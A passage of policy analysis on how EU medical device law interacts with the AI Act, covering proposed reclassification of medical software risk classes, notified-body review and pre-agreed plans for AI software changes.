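Device law therefore duplicates some of the AI Act's duties, overlaps with others and omits most of those that fall on hospitals. The omnibus power to limit equivalent requirements suits this mixture because it lets the Commission remove duplicates one at a time. The proposed Section B arrangement would remove all the duties and rely on the Commission to restore the useful ones. If the Commission did nothing, Section A would leave manufacturers with some unnecessary work, but under Section B patients would go without the protection those duties provide.

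### Which software needs a notified body

The revision could also change how much medical AI gets checked, even if devices stay in Section A. The Commission wants to adjust the risk classes for medical software so that programs with little effect on patients are no longer put in a higher class than they need. Alkhayat described this as a way to match the classes to clinical risk.

The AI Act counts a device as high-risk only if it needs a third-party assessment. If a program moved into a class that manufacturers may certify themselves, it could lose both the notified body's review and the AI Act's high-risk duties. That might be reasonable for an app that reminds people to take their tablets. For software that advises a doctor, the effect on patients depends on how closely the doctor follows the advice, which the manufacturer may not know when it chooses the class.

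The Commission also wants to let manufacturers agree with their notified body on a plan for future software changes. Manufacturers could then make those changes without a full new assessment each time. This would suit AI products, which change often. The Commission took the idea partly from the AI Act. Hospitals would still need notice of each change so they could repeat their own checks.
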